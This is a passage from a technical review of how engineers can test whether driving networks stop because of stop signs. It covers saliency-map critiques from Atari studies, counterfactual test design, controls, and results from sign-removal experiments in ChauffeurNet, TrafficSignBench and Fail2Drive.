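None of these experiments involved stop signs. PlanT 2.0 receives stop signs as boxes that mark the stopping line, so even testing it on them wouldn't show how a network uses the red octagon in a camera image. The researchers expect their findings to carry over to camera-based networks in CARLA, because most of the shortcuts come from the training data. Construction sites vary much more on real roads, so the results show only that such substitution can happen there.

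### Knowing the place

A car can also stop because a map shows a stop sign at its location. According to the Model S manual, Tesla's Traffic Light and Stop Sign Control feature uses GPS data as well as cameras and works best on roads where Teslas often drive. According to the Model Y manual, even the latest map data doesn't include all stop signs, so the feature relies heavily on the cameras. Where the map includes the sign, the stop could therefore depend on the cameras, the map or both.

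Löwens, Funke and Condurache (2026), in *Driving on Memory*, measured how far knowledge of a place can replace seeing it. They stored the internal scene descriptions that DrivoR, a camera-based planner, had produced on earlier drives, and recorded the location of each. They then removed the camera input and retrained the planner to use up to ten descriptions from within 20 metres of the car. The stored descriptions can contain the road layout and typical traffic, but not the current vehicles or traffic lights.

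| Input, in addition to the car's own motion | NAVSIM v1 score | Bench2Drive driving score |
|---|---|---|
| Cameras | 93.7 | 61.0 |
| Memories of the place | 91.1 | 34.7 |
| Nothing | 72.9 | 11.6 |

NAVSIM uses recordings of real drives and requires a single four-second plan. Planning from memory scored nearly as well there as planning from cameras, and better than planning from a detailed digital map, which scored 86.6. Löwens and colleagues looked at scenes in which the planner stopped for a crosswalk or a red light without any view of it. In most of them, the car was already braking when the test began, and its motion showed this. The falling speed and the memory of a crosswalk ahead together led the planner to keep braking and stop correctly.

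Bench2Drive is harder to pass this way because its tests are closed-loop, last longer and start with the car standing still. The memory-based planner completed only 21 of the 220 routes without an infraction. Those 21 include all five routes of one type, in which another vehicle merges onto the highway and always slowing down before the merge is enough to pass.

Löwens and colleagues don't report results for stop signs separately. A memory should preserve a stop sign well, since the sign stays in place for years. A car that relied on memory might therefore stop correctly at every familiar sign but miss one that went up last week. But Löwens and colleagues had retrained their planner to use memories, so its high score shows that a planner can score well on NAVSIM without seeing the scene. It doesn't show that camera-based planners ignore their cameras.

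An ordinary network, with no separate memory, might also memorise places during training. Löwens and colleagues trained the camera-based planner without any recordings from Pittsburgh and tested it there. It scored 42.7 on the newer version of NAVSIM, compared with 39.0 for a planner whose training included the city. Withholding two simulated towns from Bench2Drive made almost no difference (61.2 against 61.0). Memorised locations are therefore unlikely to explain the planner's overall scores. They could still explain its stops at particular junctions, which an engineer can check by testing the car at stop signs on roads outside its training data.

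## Do explanations read from saliency maps survive when the scene is changed?

If a car stops because of a stop sign, it should still stop when the van parked behind the sign is gone, or when the sign is a metre further along the verge. Any explanation read from a saliency map implies predictions like these about altered scenes. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, tested predictions of this kind on agents that play Atari video games. These agents are networks trained by reinforcement learning, so they learn by trial and error which actions earn a high score. Games suit this kind of test because researchers can move an object inside the game and let the game redraw the screen, which is much harder to do with a recording of a street.

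### Forty-six claims, three tests

Atrey and colleagues first surveyed how other researchers had used saliency maps of such agents. Of 90 papers, 11 used the maps as evidence about behaviour, and these contained 46 claims. In all 46, the researchers took the bright regions to be what the agent was focusing on. In 40, they also explained what the agent was doing, but they supported only three with further experimental evidence.

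Researchers tested two of those three claims by changing the game. In Ms. Pac-Man, they suspected that an agent had memorised its route, so they placed an extra pellet right beside it. The agent carried on without eating the pellet. In Space Invaders, they inverted a triangular formation of ships, and the agent kept shooting from the left, although this no longer worked. The third claim was that an agent steering a submarine had not learned to surface when its oxygen ran low. In further runs, it usually suffocated.

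Atrey and colleagues criticise many of the other claims as subjective. A saliency map doesn't define "aiming", for instance, so two people who disagree about whether a bright patch shows it can't settle the question from the map. They also call some claims unfalsifiable, meaning that no observation could prove them wrong, such as the claim that an agent had "misunderstood" a diver as an enemy. Another claim in the survey, that an agent in a racing game "celebrates in advance" when the map brightens on the countdown to its target, looks just as hard to test. "The car noticed the stop sign" is also unfalsifiable unless someone specifies what the car would have done if it had not noticed the sign.

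They suspect that expectations also play a part. People understand a game by sorting it into objects with roles, such as balls and enemies, and then assume that the network does the same.

### The stop-sign claim in testable form

Their remedy is a template with three parts: a concept is salient, so the agent has learned a certain representation, which results in a certain behaviour. The engineer's claim about the junction would become:

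The stop sign is salient, so the network has learned to identify a stop sign that faces its own lane, which makes the car stop at the line.

The heatmap supports only the first part of the explanation. The representation in the middle is a guess, and other guesses fit the same map. For example, the network may have learned to identify any red object on a pole, in which case it would also stop for a red advertising board. Once the guess is written down, researchers can look for a scene in which it fails.

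Finding such a scene requires a change, and Atrey and colleagues distinguish three kinds. The road examples here are new to this report.

| Intervention | What changes | Example on the road |
|---|---|---|
| Distortion | Only the pixels | Blurring the sign in the camera image |
| Semantics-preserving | The scene, but not the concept under test | Moving the sign a metre along the verge |
| Fat-hand | The scene and, unintentionally, other things that matter | Moving the car back until the sign is out of view, which also takes it away from the junction |

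Most saliency methods that hide part of an image do so by distorting it. Atrey and colleagues, writing about networks that play games, object that the game could never have produced such an image, so the network's response to it may mean little. They prefer semantics-preserving changes, but whether a change preserves semantics depends on which concept has to stay the same. If a stop sign is moved to the far side of the crossing, the scene still contains a stop sign, but the sign no longer applies to the car's lane. Mirroring the screen is harmless in some games, but mirroring a street scene reverses the lettering and puts traffic on the wrong side.

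### Moving tunnels, false scores and nearby enemies

In Breakout, the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks. A strong agent often cuts a tunnel through the wall, after which the ball bounces behind it and scores quickly. Saliency maps can be bright on the tunnel, and a popular explanation is that agents learn to aim at it. Atrey and colleagues tested this by shifting the whole pattern of bricks sideways. If the explanation were right, the bright patch should have moved with the tunnel. Instead, it faded when the bricks moved left and grew stronger when they moved right. Because the paddle had been on the right, they also moved the ball and paddle to the left, but this did not restore the original pattern. The brightness apparently depended on where the tunnel was, not just on whether there was one.

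In Amidar, the player has to cover every path on a board while avoiding enemies. The displayed score was often as bright on the saliency map as the player's figure. The game is deterministic, so the agent could have been using the score to tell how far along a familiar route it was. Atrey and colleagues falsified the displayed score in four ways and compared each with normal play over 1,000 time steps, averaging 50 runs. They correlated changes in the agent's reward with changes in the score's saliency, which they measured by masking objects.

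| Change to the displayed score | Correlation | Share of variation in common |
|---|---|---|
| Reset to 0 every 5 to 20 steps | 0.274 | 7.5% |
| Replaced by a random number every 5 to 20 steps | 0.142 | 2.0% |
| Frozen for the whole game | 0.041 | 0.2% |
| Counted down from 3,000 | 0.119 | 1.4% |

The agent's reward differed from normal in all four cases, usually because the agent died early, but the score's brightness in the saliency map followed almost the same course as before. The paper's main text describes all but one of the correlations as statistically insignificant. By the p-values in its appendix, however, three of the four are significant, though weak. After an agent died, the researchers carried its last reward forward and set the saliency to zero, so the deaths may account for some of the correlation.

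In saliency maps of an agent playing Amidar, enemies seemed to get brighter as they approached the player, which suggested that the agent had learned to spot nearby enemies and avoid them. Atrey and colleagues compared distance and saliency over 1,000 frames and concluded that the two were unrelated. That is roughly right for object masking, where the correlations for the five enemies ranged from −0.298 to 0.119. But with Greydanus and colleagues' blurring method, all five enemies were slightly brighter when they were closer (correlations of −0.19 to −0.32), which fits the hypothesis.

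The researchers then moved the enemies, and the pattern largely disappeared. With blurring, only one enemy still showed a significant effect, and it was weaker (−0.126). The samples for the other four were smaller, so the researchers could have missed a weak effect. Still, the result suggests most of the original association came from something else that tends to change as an enemy approaches.

### Was the map wrong, or the reading of it?

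The score experiment is less damaging to saliency maps than it may seem. Suppose a network stops for a red octagon and drives on for a green disc on the same pole. Hiding either one would change the output, so both would be bright on the map, even though one makes the car stop and the other makes it drive on. The Amidar agent may likewise have depended on the score throughout, including when a false score misled it. The map had identified a real influence that few people would have guessed, but it didn't show how the agent used the score or which changes would cause trouble.

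Similarly, in the tunnel experiment, if the network's behavior is tied to one part of the screen, an accurate saliency map should change when the bricks move. The experiment therefore counts against the explanation that the agent aims at tunnels, but it doesn't show that the map misrepresented the network.

Atrey and colleagues mostly tested whether saliency stayed the same, not whether the agent's actions did. They do not report whether the agent sent the ball towards the relocated tunnel or dodged the relocated enemies. Only the score experiment measured performance, using total reward rather than individual moves. An engineer who copied the tunnel experiment at a junction would move the stop sign and check whether it was still bright on the saliency map, but not whether the car still stopped.

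The evidence also covers only two simple games and one training method (A2C), and the researchers chose hypotheses that they found atypical, interesting or popular. Their agents had no memory, and they warn that repeated changes of this kind would work poorly on agents with memory. Tesla's network uses half a minute of video, so it is much closer to an agent with memory.

### Later tests of game-playing agents

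Huber, Limmer and André (2021), in *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, object that Atrey and colleagues relied on people inspecting maps both to form hypotheses and to check them. They instead use an automatic test that begins with the screen hidden and uncovers 84 pixels at a time, from most to least important according to the map. If the map is good, the network's preference for its original action should return quickly.

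They compared five methods on four games, using 1,000 screens from each, and no method did well on every version of the test. When random noise hid the screen, uncovering pixels in random order did slightly better than all five methods in two of the games. Tuning two methods for the noise improved their results, but they then did about as badly as random order when black hid the screen. This suggests that a map made with grey squares mainly measures the network's sensitivity to grey squares.

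The best recent defence of saliency comes from Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They added up the saliency on each object over 50 screens and compared agents trained with four methods. In Breakout, agents trained with two of the methods had about 60% of their saliency on the bricks, while those trained with the other two, including A2C, had about 20%. When the researchers changed the colour of the bricks, agents in the 60% group failed almost completely at times during training, while the others played about as well as before. Recolouring the score display and the wall, which had little saliency, made no measurable difference to any of the agents.

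They also trained agents on versions of Pong with two balls and made each agent choose which to hit. Agents usually chose the ball with more saliency, even after the balls swapped colours. These results show that saliency can predict which changes will matter. Three other saliency methods gave similar profiles. But the predictions are about averages over many screens and groups of agents, whereas the engineer wants to explain one stop. Although the A2C agents had a fifth of their saliency on the bricks, the new colour didn't affect them. Beylier and colleagues say that saliency profiles alone cannot establish whether a policy uses a feature.

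An explanation can hold for one object and fail for another, as experiments on CoinRun show. In this game, the player runs past obstacles to reach a coin. *Understanding RL Vision* used saliency to find the internal features that an agent relied on to detect various objects. The researchers then edited the network to block the feature that detected buzzsaws. Over 10,000 levels, deaths from buzzsaws rose from 0.37% to 12.76%, while other failures barely changed. Making buzzsaws invisible to the unedited agent raised the figure to 32.20%, so the feature mattered but was not the agent's only way of detecting them.

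The maps also highlighted the coin, which was always at the far end of the level. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports that when researchers moved the coin after training agents in the same way, the agents generally ignored it and ran on to the end. The published agent whose maps had highlighted the coin did the same. Those maps explained the agent's estimate of its chances of success, not its choice of action. In training, a visible coin meant the end was near, so it could raise the estimate without attracting the agent.

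If stop signs always appear with a painted line during training, a driving network may learn to stop for the line instead of the sign, just as an agent may learn to go to the place where a coin always appears instead of to the coin itself. More varied training can help. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), an agent trained with coins placed anywhere in the last fifth of the level learned to collect them wherever they were.

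### What people take from a map

Even an accurate map is useful only if people draw the right conclusions from it. Greydanus and colleagues built a case in which they knew the right answer. They trained one agent with "hint pixels" at the top of the screen that encoded an expert's next move, and another with random hint pixels. The two agents' play looked alike, but their maps clearly differed.

The researchers then showed videos of both agents to 31 students. Without maps, 35.5% chose the agent trained on random hints as the more robust player. After seeing the maps, 58.1% did, though about a quarter still preferred the agent that relied on hints. All the students saw the plain videos first, so watching a second time may also have helped. The hints were also easy to notice because they were a separate row of dots that didn't belong in the scene, unlike a stop sign at a junction.

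*Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019) reports a larger experiment in which 124 people watched an agent play a strategy game and then described how it worked. Some saw saliency maps, some saw bars showing the rewards the agent predicted for each action, some saw both and some saw neither. People who saw maps gave somewhat better descriptions than those who did not, but the difference fell short of the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.086). People who saw bars, which give information about rewards that a heatmap leaves out, gave significantly better descriptions than those who did not (p = 0.012). People who saw both did clearly better than people who saw neither (p = 0.005). The researchers had told participants that the maps were like "where the eyeballs of the AI fall", which could lead people to assume that the agent understands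 what it "looks" at.

Predicting what a network will do next is a harder test of understanding. In *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks*, saliency maps were no more helpful than plain screenshots for predicting Pac-Man's next move. *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) reports that people learned from the maps about some features that affected an image classifier, but that the maps helped them very little in predicting its output on new images. An engineer trying to predict whether the car will stop at the next sign has the same difficulty.

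Müller (2024), in *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance*, reviewed 68 user studies of saliency maps for image classifiers and related systems. Of the 47 that included a comparison without maps, the share reporting each result on at least one measure was 55.3% for a benefit, 29.8% for harm and 70.2% for no effect. A single study could report all three. The choice of saliency method made little difference. When the task was to understand the AI, the maps usually helped only when the AI's output was wrong. If that carries over to driving, a heatmap is least useful when the car has stopped correctly, even though a highlighted stop sign looks most convincing then.

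### For exploring, not for explaining

Researchers still cite Atrey and colleagues' conclusion that saliency maps are a tool for exploring an agent's behaviour, not for explaining it. Maier, Bayer and Krauss (2026), in *A Differentiable Atari VCS*, add that nobody can check an explanation of a trained network against its inner workings, because nobody knows them. They rebuilt the Atari console in software so that researchers can compute gradients through a machine whose operations are all known. Testing saliency methods on it could expose faulty ones, although the console runs a fixed program and has not learned anything.

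The survey supports the verdict well as a criticism of how researchers were using the maps, since 37 of the 40 explanations came without further experimental evidence. The experiments show that a plausible explanation can fail when the scene changes, but three hypotheses about two games are too few to estimate how often this happens. The experiments also don't justify the paper's broader statement that saliency maps "cannot be trusted to reflect causal relationships" between concepts and behaviour, because in Amidar the map did highlight something that affected the agent's play. Beylier and colleagues found that saliency can even predict which changes will cause an agent to fail, but they had to make the changes to find this out. On this evidence, a stop sign that is bright on the map is a good reason to test whether the sign influenced the braking, and the explanation should be accepted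 only if the test supports it.

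## How should a test of the stop sign's influence be designed?

The most direct way to test the sign's influence is a counterfactual test, which compares the policy's action in a scene with its action in the same scene after one intervention. An engineer could remove the sign from the camera images and see whether the car still stops. Such a test is easy to run and easy to misread, so it helps to follow a fixed procedure:

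1. State the claim, and the result that would refute it.
2. Choose which output to measure.
3. Edit the scene.
4. Run the network on the original and the edited versions.
5. Compare the difference with the differences in control scenes, where the edit shouldn't matter.

### What to claim and what to measure

Before running the test, the engineer should write down a prediction specific enough to be refuted, such as "Without the sign, the car will stop at this junction at least 50 percentage points less often." "The sign matters" is too vague. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) took this approach in *Beyond the Leaderboard*, when they edited pedestrians out of real camera images to see how driving policies reacted. After studying 88 images from Boston, they committed to seven predictions and rules for judging them, then tested the predictions on 148 images from Singapore, where three failed.

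"Stop" needs a definition too. Luo, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models*, count a planned path as a stop at the line only if it meets three conditions:

- The car moves less than 5 cm in each of two consecutive half-seconds.
- The front bumper ends up no more than 0.3 m past the line.
- The car stops no more than 5 m short of where a rule-based expert driver would.

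An engineer should record early stops and unnecessary braking separately, and should also note when braking begins, because removing the sign might delay the braking without preventing the stop.

Measuring only how far the planned path moves can hide what changed. In Yang, Huang and colleagues' tests, the pedestrian clearly changed the plan in 121 cases. The car kept further away in 43 of them and came closer in 42.

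Some networks also state a reason in words, but the stated reason is a poor substitute for measuring the braking. In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) removed the object that a network had named as its reason. The network then gave a new reason that no longer mentioned the object, but its planned path didn't always follow that reason. Even in unedited scenes, the network Alpamayo-1.5 ended up on the side it had announced in only 71 of 155 cases.

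### Removing a sign and adding one

Removing the sign tests whether it is necessary for the stop in this scene, and adding a sign where nothing else calls for a stop tests whether it is sufficient. The same network can appear to depend on the sign in one test and ignore it in the other.

*Self-Supervised Relevance Modelling in Autonomous Driving via Counterfactual Analysis* (Lusvarghi, Gozalvez and Urbano Hidalgo, 2026) illustrates this with a car that waits to turn left at a T-junction while two other cars approach. If either car disappears, the waiting car still has to yield to the other, so both would seem irrelevant in a removal test. The paper's method therefore starts from an empty road and adds one object at a time, which would show that each car is enough to make the turning car wait.

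Their method has the opposite weakness. If a network stops only when it detects both a sign and a white line, adding either one alone to an empty road won't make it stop. The method also measures an object's effect by itself, which may differ from its effect in the original scene.

An engineer can avoid both problems by testing all four combinations. In the invented example below, "other cues" means everything at the junction besides the stop sign that might make the car stop, such as the painted word and crossing traffic. The percentages show how often the car stops.

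| | Other cues present | Other cues absent |
|---|---|---|
| Sign present | 98% | 60% |
| Sign absent | 95% | 4% |
| Difference made by the sign | 3 points | 56 points |

The right-hand column shows that, without the other cues, adding the sign raises the stopping rate from 4% to 60%. Removing the sign from the original scene lowers the rate by only 3 points, because the other cues at this junction are nearly always enough to make the network stop. An engineer who ran only the removal test might wrongly conclude that the network ignores signs.

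Someone who only added a sign to an empty junction could make the opposite mistake. If the car then stopped 60% of the time, they might conclude that the sign explains the original stop, although the car would have stopped in the original scene 95% of the time without it. The 60% rate also means that the car misses two stops in five when the sign is the only cue, as it could be at a quiet junction where the paint has worn away.

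The 3-point difference is small partly because, with the other cues present, the network misses only 5% of stops even without the sign. Adding the sign reduces that to 2%, a cut of 60%. When the other cues are absent, the sign reduces missed stops from 96% to 40%, a cut of 58%. The sign therefore prevents about the same share of missed stops in both cases, as we'd expect if the sign and the other cues each gave the network a separate chance to stop.

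Small differences also take more runs to detect. The engineer would need nearly 600 independent runs of each version for an 80% chance of detecting the 3-point difference at the usual 5% significance level, but only about a dozen for the 56-point difference. With 20 runs of each version, the removal test would probably fail to detect the sign's effect.

### When the network reacts to the edit

The main objection to these tests is that an edited image may be unlike anything in the network's training, so the network may be responding to the edit itself. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (2021) argues that the response to such an image depends partly on chance factors such as the network's random initial weights. If the car drives on after someone covers the sign with a black box, the network may be responding to the box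 rather than to the sign's absence.

The usual ways of editing a scene differ in how far they are open to this objection.

| Edit | What the network receives | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Black box | A black shape in place of the sign | The shape is a new object that may affect braking |
| Blur | A smeared version of the sign | A red smudge on a pole may still be enough for a stop |
| Inpainting | Generated background in place of the sign | Traces of the sign or of the edit may remain |
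| Simulator edit | A newly rendered scene without the sign | The result may not carry over to real images |
| Training on edited scenes | An edit that is familiar from training | Retraining produces a different network |

Inpainting fills the gap with a plausible background, but it has to remove every trace of the object. Manalu and colleagues asked five people to rate three inpainting methods from 1 to 5. The best averaged 4.61, compared with 3.65 and 3.40 for the others, probably because it also removed shadows, reflections and glare. They still rejected some edits, for example where the red glow of a tail light remained after the car was removed. The object also has to disappear from every frame and every camera. For Alpamayo-1.5 alone, removing 157 objects took 1,332 masks.

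An edited image that looks natural to people may still contain artifacts that affect a network, so Yang, Huang and colleagues ran two further checks. A separate object detector found the pedestrian in all of the original images and in 8.5% of the edited ones. They also pasted inpainted patches onto empty road. These patches had 5% to 17% of the effect of removing a pedestrian, so most of that effect did not come from the inpainting.

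In a simulator, an engineer can delete the sign and render the scene again without leaving a patch. *Fail2Drive* (2026), a set of driving tests in the CARLA simulator, includes pairs of scenes in which the stop sign is covered in one and in plain view in the other. Other pairs differ in whether a braking car's brake lights are on. Simulated edits are most convincing for networks trained in the same simulator, because every simulated image is somewhat unfamiliar to a network trained on real roads.

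Luo and colleagues combine the two approaches. They reconstruct real streets in three dimensions, insert objects and render the scene from wherever the car goes. In one set of tests, they insert stop signs at junctions without traffic lights. But if a junction has neither a stop line nor a crosswalk, they also add a stop line, so a stop there could be due to either the sign or the line. In their control scenes, which use different junctions, the sign is on the crossing street, where it doesn't apply to the car. A stricter design would keep the junction the same and test the sign alone, the line alone, both and neither.

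### Training a network to expect removals

Another answer to the objection is to include removals in training. Li and colleagues did this in *Who Make Drivers Stop?* with a network that labels short driving clips "Go" or "Stop". During training, they masked one randomly chosen vehicle or pedestrian in each "Go" clip that had more than one, and kept the "Go" label. They reasoned that a driver who goes past several pedestrians on the sidewalk would also have gone if one had been absent. They couldn't do the same with "Stop" clips because they didn't know which object had caused the stop.

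The table shows how well the object whose removal most favoured "Go" matched the object that people had marked as the driver's reason. Each figure averages the results at ten thresholds for how closely the two outlines must overlap.

| Driver's reason for stopping or swerving | Random choice of object | Masking, without removals in training | Masking, with removals in training |
|---|---|---|---|
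| Crossing vehicle | 15.1% | 34.4% | 43.0% |
| Crossing pedestrian | 7.1% | 18.9% | 27.0% |
| Parked vehicle | 6.4% | 24.7% | 39.8% |
| Congestion | 5.5% | 79.7% | 81.0% |

Training with removals helped in all four situations, though only slightly in congestion, where the cause is usually the large vehicle straight ahead. But these figures measure agreement with the human driver's reason. If the network stopped for something else and the method correctly identified it, the answer would count as an error.

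The training may also have introduced a new bias. Masks appeared only in "Go" clips, so the network could have learned that a mask means "Go". Masking anything in a "Stop" clip would then make "Go" more likely. One example from Li and colleagues may reflect this bias. When a group of pedestrians was crossing, masking any one of them gave a high score for "Go", although the car should still have stopped for the others. Li and colleagues suspected that their masking method also weakened the network's view of the neighbouring pedestrians. When they painted out each pedestrian by hand, the scores fell. Both explanations fit these results, and under either one the mask did more than remove one pedestrian.

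Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, make this kind of training part of their definition of a faithful explanation. The definition has two conditions:

- *Agreement*: the explanation predicts the effect of an intervention to within a stated tolerance. If Δ is the observed change in the output, Δ̂ the predicted change and ξ the tolerance, then |Δ − Δ̂| ≤ ξ.
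- *Validity*: the intervention belongs to a family that the model's training has prepared it for.

Suppose an engineer takes a bright stop sign in the saliency map as a prediction that removing the sign will lower the stopping rate by 50 percentage points, give or take 10. At the invented junction, the rate drops by 3 points, so the explanation fails on agreement. If the engineer had instead covered the sign with a black box, and the training data contained no black boxes, the test would have failed on validity and wouldn't count for or against the explanation.

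Madsen and colleagues wrote the definition for language models, and they trained their own model on text with some words hidden. Applying the definition to driving is harder because hiding a sign is different from removing it. A network trained with masked patches may treat a mask as a possible hidden object, which a careful driver would slow down for. The engineer wants to know what the car does when there is visibly no sign. Ordinary training includes many junctions without signs, so a clean removal may be valid without any special training. Some combinations will still be rare, such as the word STOP on the road with no sign beside it.

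Another problem with retraining a network just for the test is that the results no longer apply to the deployed network. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) makes this objection to a method that removes the important features and retrains the model. *F-Fidelity* (2024) uses a related method, which fine-tunes a copy of the model on randomly masked inputs and tests the copy. If the engineer wants to know why this car stopped, the network in the car must already have been trained on masked inputs.

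### Controls

Even a careful edit needs a comparison. The engineer can use the same method to remove an irrelevant object of the same size and at a similar distance, such as an advertising board. If removing the board lowers the stopping rate as much as removing the sign does, the drop is probably due to the editing itself rather than the sign's absence. The sizes need to match because, as *F-Fidelity* points out, the amount removed affects the result.

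It also helps to measure how much the network reacts to other changes in the image. Yang, Huang and colleagues darkened their images to imitate night. For all six policies, removing the pedestrian moved the planned path less than half as far as darkening the image did. Darkening isn't a perfect control, since a careful driver might slow down at night, but three of the policies planned to drive faster in the darkened images.

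The engineer also needs scenes in which the car should keep going, because a car that always stops would pass any test at a stop sign. Luo and colleagues found a similar planner when they tested reactions to pedestrians who step out from behind a vehicle. Before any extra training, it avoided a collision in 96.7% of checks, but it also braked unnecessarily in every check without a pedestrian. When they left pedestrian-free scenes out of another planner's training, its collision-free rate rose from 75.1% to 94.4%, but the distance it covered in scenes without a pedestrian fell from 66.9% to 22.4% of the expert's.

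Many planners involve randomness, so a single pair of runs may differ by chance. Manalu and colleagues used the same random seed, the number that fixes the random choices, for the original and edited scenes, and repeated each comparison with three seeds. Lusvarghi and Gozalvez counted an effect only if it was larger than 99% of the changes they got from just reordering their planner's list of objects. More seeds don't make up for too few junctions. Luo and colleagues' final stop-sign test had 248 events, but the car had to stop at only two of the intersections, and they counted only ten independent approaches.

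The sign's influence may also change as the car gets closer. Gerstenecker and colleagues found that their planner's reaction to a parked car reversed at less than six metres. Late tests are especially hard to interpret because the car is already braking. Luo and colleagues calculate their main stopping score 1.5 seconds before their simulation's expert driver stops. That driver normally brakes at 2.5 metres per second squared, so it is then moving at 3.75 metres per second and has less than 3 metres to go. Both networks they tested on stop signs receive the car's speed and acceleration, so they might complete the stop without using the sign. The engineer should therefore remove the sign from the moment it comes into view, and measure the network's plan at several distances, including some before braking starts.

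An engineer can do all of this in open-loop tests, but closed-loop runs are also necessary because small effects can build up or cancel out once the network's actions determine what it observes next. In *VLADriveBench* (2026), a benchmark for driving networks that reason in words, inserting text about accelerating made one network plan longer paths in open-loop tests, but in closed-loop runs the car drove slightly slower than normal (6.35 metres per second against 6.45).

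Open-loop and closed-loop results can differ greatly. Luo and colleagues trained the AutoVLA network on scenes with hidden pedestrians, which raised its collision-free rate in open-loop tests from 26.1% to 57.9%. In closed-loop tests, where the network controlled the car, the same training raised its rate of collisions with pedestrians from 35.6% to 74.9%. An open-loop test isolates the sign's effect on the plan at one moment, while a closed-loop test shows whether that effect determines if the car stops.

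### Where the saliency map comes in

Testing every combination of cues quickly becomes a lot of work, since six cues already give 64 versions of a scene before any repeats. A saliency map can help the engineer choose which cues to test first. If it is bright on the sign, the painted word and a crossing car, those three give eight versions. The map may also highlight a cue nobody had thought of, such as a red shop front behind the sign.

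Lusvarghi and Gozalvez's results give some idea of how good such a shortlist might be, although they used attention scores for road users in a simulator. At intersections, when a strict cut-off picked out one object, removing it changed the plan about half the time. With a looser cut-off, the scores identified about 85% of the relevant objects in scenes with only one, but about 48% in scenes with two.

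A shortlist based only on brightness could therefore miss the second cue, the one that makes a removal test misleading. The engineer should include the painted word and the crossing traffic even if they are dark on the saliency map, along with inputs that a camera heatmap can't show, such as the car's speed and its stored map. The engineer should also draw up the shortlist from one set of junctions and run the test on another, so that a chance pattern in the first set isn't mistaken for a real effect.

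## What happened when signs were removed, hidden or altered?

Researchers have seldom edited a stop sign and then checked whether the car still stopped. The clearest results come from planners that receive the sign as a drawn symbol or an entry in a list, because researchers can delete it without leaving editing artifacts. There is less evidence for camera images, the input that the engineer's heatmap covers.

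### Deleting the sign from a drawing

In 2018, Bansal and colleagues ran an early removal test on ChauffeurNet, Waymo's planner. They simulated 20 scenarios with and without stop signs drawn on the planner's top-down map, keeping other conditions constant. They report correct behaviour in every case, which presumably means the car stopped when the map showed a sign and drove on when it didn't.

This is strong evidence that the sign caused the stops in those scenes. The lanes, kerbs and crosswalks stayed on the map, so they weren't enough on their own to stop the car. Removing the sign from the drawn map left no patch for the network to react to, and the training data must have included plenty of roads without stop signs. The tests were also closed-loop, so the planner couldn't rely on a human driver having already slowed down. But Bansal and colleagues trained every version with some of the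 car's past positions hidden, so the experiment doesn't show whether hiding them was necessary.

Twenty clean results are much weaker evidence of reliability. If the planner fails in a fraction p of such scenarios, the chance of no failures in 20 independent ones is (1 − p)²⁰. That chance falls to 5% when

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 0.14.

At 95% confidence, the results are therefore compatible with failure at up to about 14% of stop signs. Lowering this limit to 1% would require about 300 scenarios with no failures.

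The 20 scenarios may not have been independent either. For a different test, in which the planner had to pass a parked car, Bansal and colleagues made 20 scenarios by combining four locations with five starting speeds. If they built the stop-sign set the same way and the starting speed never affected the result, there would be only four independent trials, and the limit would rise to about 53%.

The small sample matters less for the causal question because the effect was so large. If the scenarios were independent, the car stops at least 86% of the time with the sign and at most 14% of the time without it (each limit at 95% confidence), a difference of at least 72 percentage points.

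The main limitation is that the stop sign was a symbol on a map that Waymo had prepared in advance. The car detected other vehicles and traffic lights with its lasers and cameras, but it didn't have to detect stop signs. If a truck knocked down a sign, the symbol would still be on the map and the car should still stop. The experiment shows that the planner used the symbol, but it can't show what a network would do with a stop sign in a photograph.

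### Removing the sign's identity

*TrafficSignBench* also uses no cameras, but it covers many more signs. It places 34 traffic signs in simulated scenes based on real Moscow street maps and automatically checks whether a planner obeys them. Fine-tuning PlanT 2.0 on the best drives of several rule-following planners raised the share of episodes in which the model both obeyed the sign and reached its destination from 5.9% to 72.3%.

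To check that the fine-tuned planner was responding to the signs, the researchers ran 580 episodes with and without information about the type of sign. The planner gets this information from a list of nearby objects and a memory of the sign currently in force, so the researchers removed it from both. The sign stayed in the scene as an unlabelled object.

| Group of signs | Episodes | Obeyed, sign identified | Obeyed, sign unlabelled |
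|---|---|---|---|
| Priority | 120 | 71.4% | 18.5% |
| Speed | 80 | 98.8% | 18.8% |
| Obstacles | 160 | 89.4% | 11.9% |
| Routing | 220 | 98.2% | 50.9% |
| All | 580 | 90.3% | 28.9% |

A drop of 61 points is good evidence that the planner had learned to act on particular signs and hadn't just become generally more careful. The routing figure of 50.9% probably overstates how often the unlabelled version obeyed the signs, because a car that crashes or gets stuck before it can break the rule may count as having obeyed it. Only 23.4% of those episodes ended with the sign obeyed and the destination reached.

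Compliance with the crosswalk sign stayed at 100% because of the road markings and pedestrians, which raised the average for the priority group. Without the crosswalk episodes, compliance in that group fell from roughly 65% to 2%, based on about 20 episodes per sign. The developers had timed traffic on the main road to arrive just as the car did, so crossing traffic was evidently no substitute for the sign. By contrast, the self-play policy trained on the map of Tartu stopped at stop signs only for traffic.

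The planner succeeded in all 20 crosswalk episodes in this experiment, but those episodes were probably easier than average. Over the full test set, it obeyed the crosswalk sign only about 81% of the time. At that rate, it would have about a 1.5% chance of succeeding in 20 out of 20 randomly chosen episodes.

It is unclear whether any of this applies to stop signs. The paper's text names only some of the 34 signs, and the stop sign is not among them, although one passage mentions braking before a stop line. If the set includes the stop sign, it would belong in the priority group.

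Every sign presumably had a label during fine-tuning, so the unlabelled objects may have been new to the planner, and some of the violations could be a reaction to that. Labelling the sign as a different sign would have been a useful control. As with ChauffeurNet, the test leaves out perception, because the planner never has to detect or read a sign in an image.

### Snow, stickers and missing paint

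*Fail2Drive*, a benchmark from the team behind PlanT 2.0, comes closer to the engineer's question because it alters stop signs that are visible to cameras. The team added textures such as snow and stickers to stop signs in the CARLA simulator, then compared each route with the same route with a clean sign. They examined four driving models closely.

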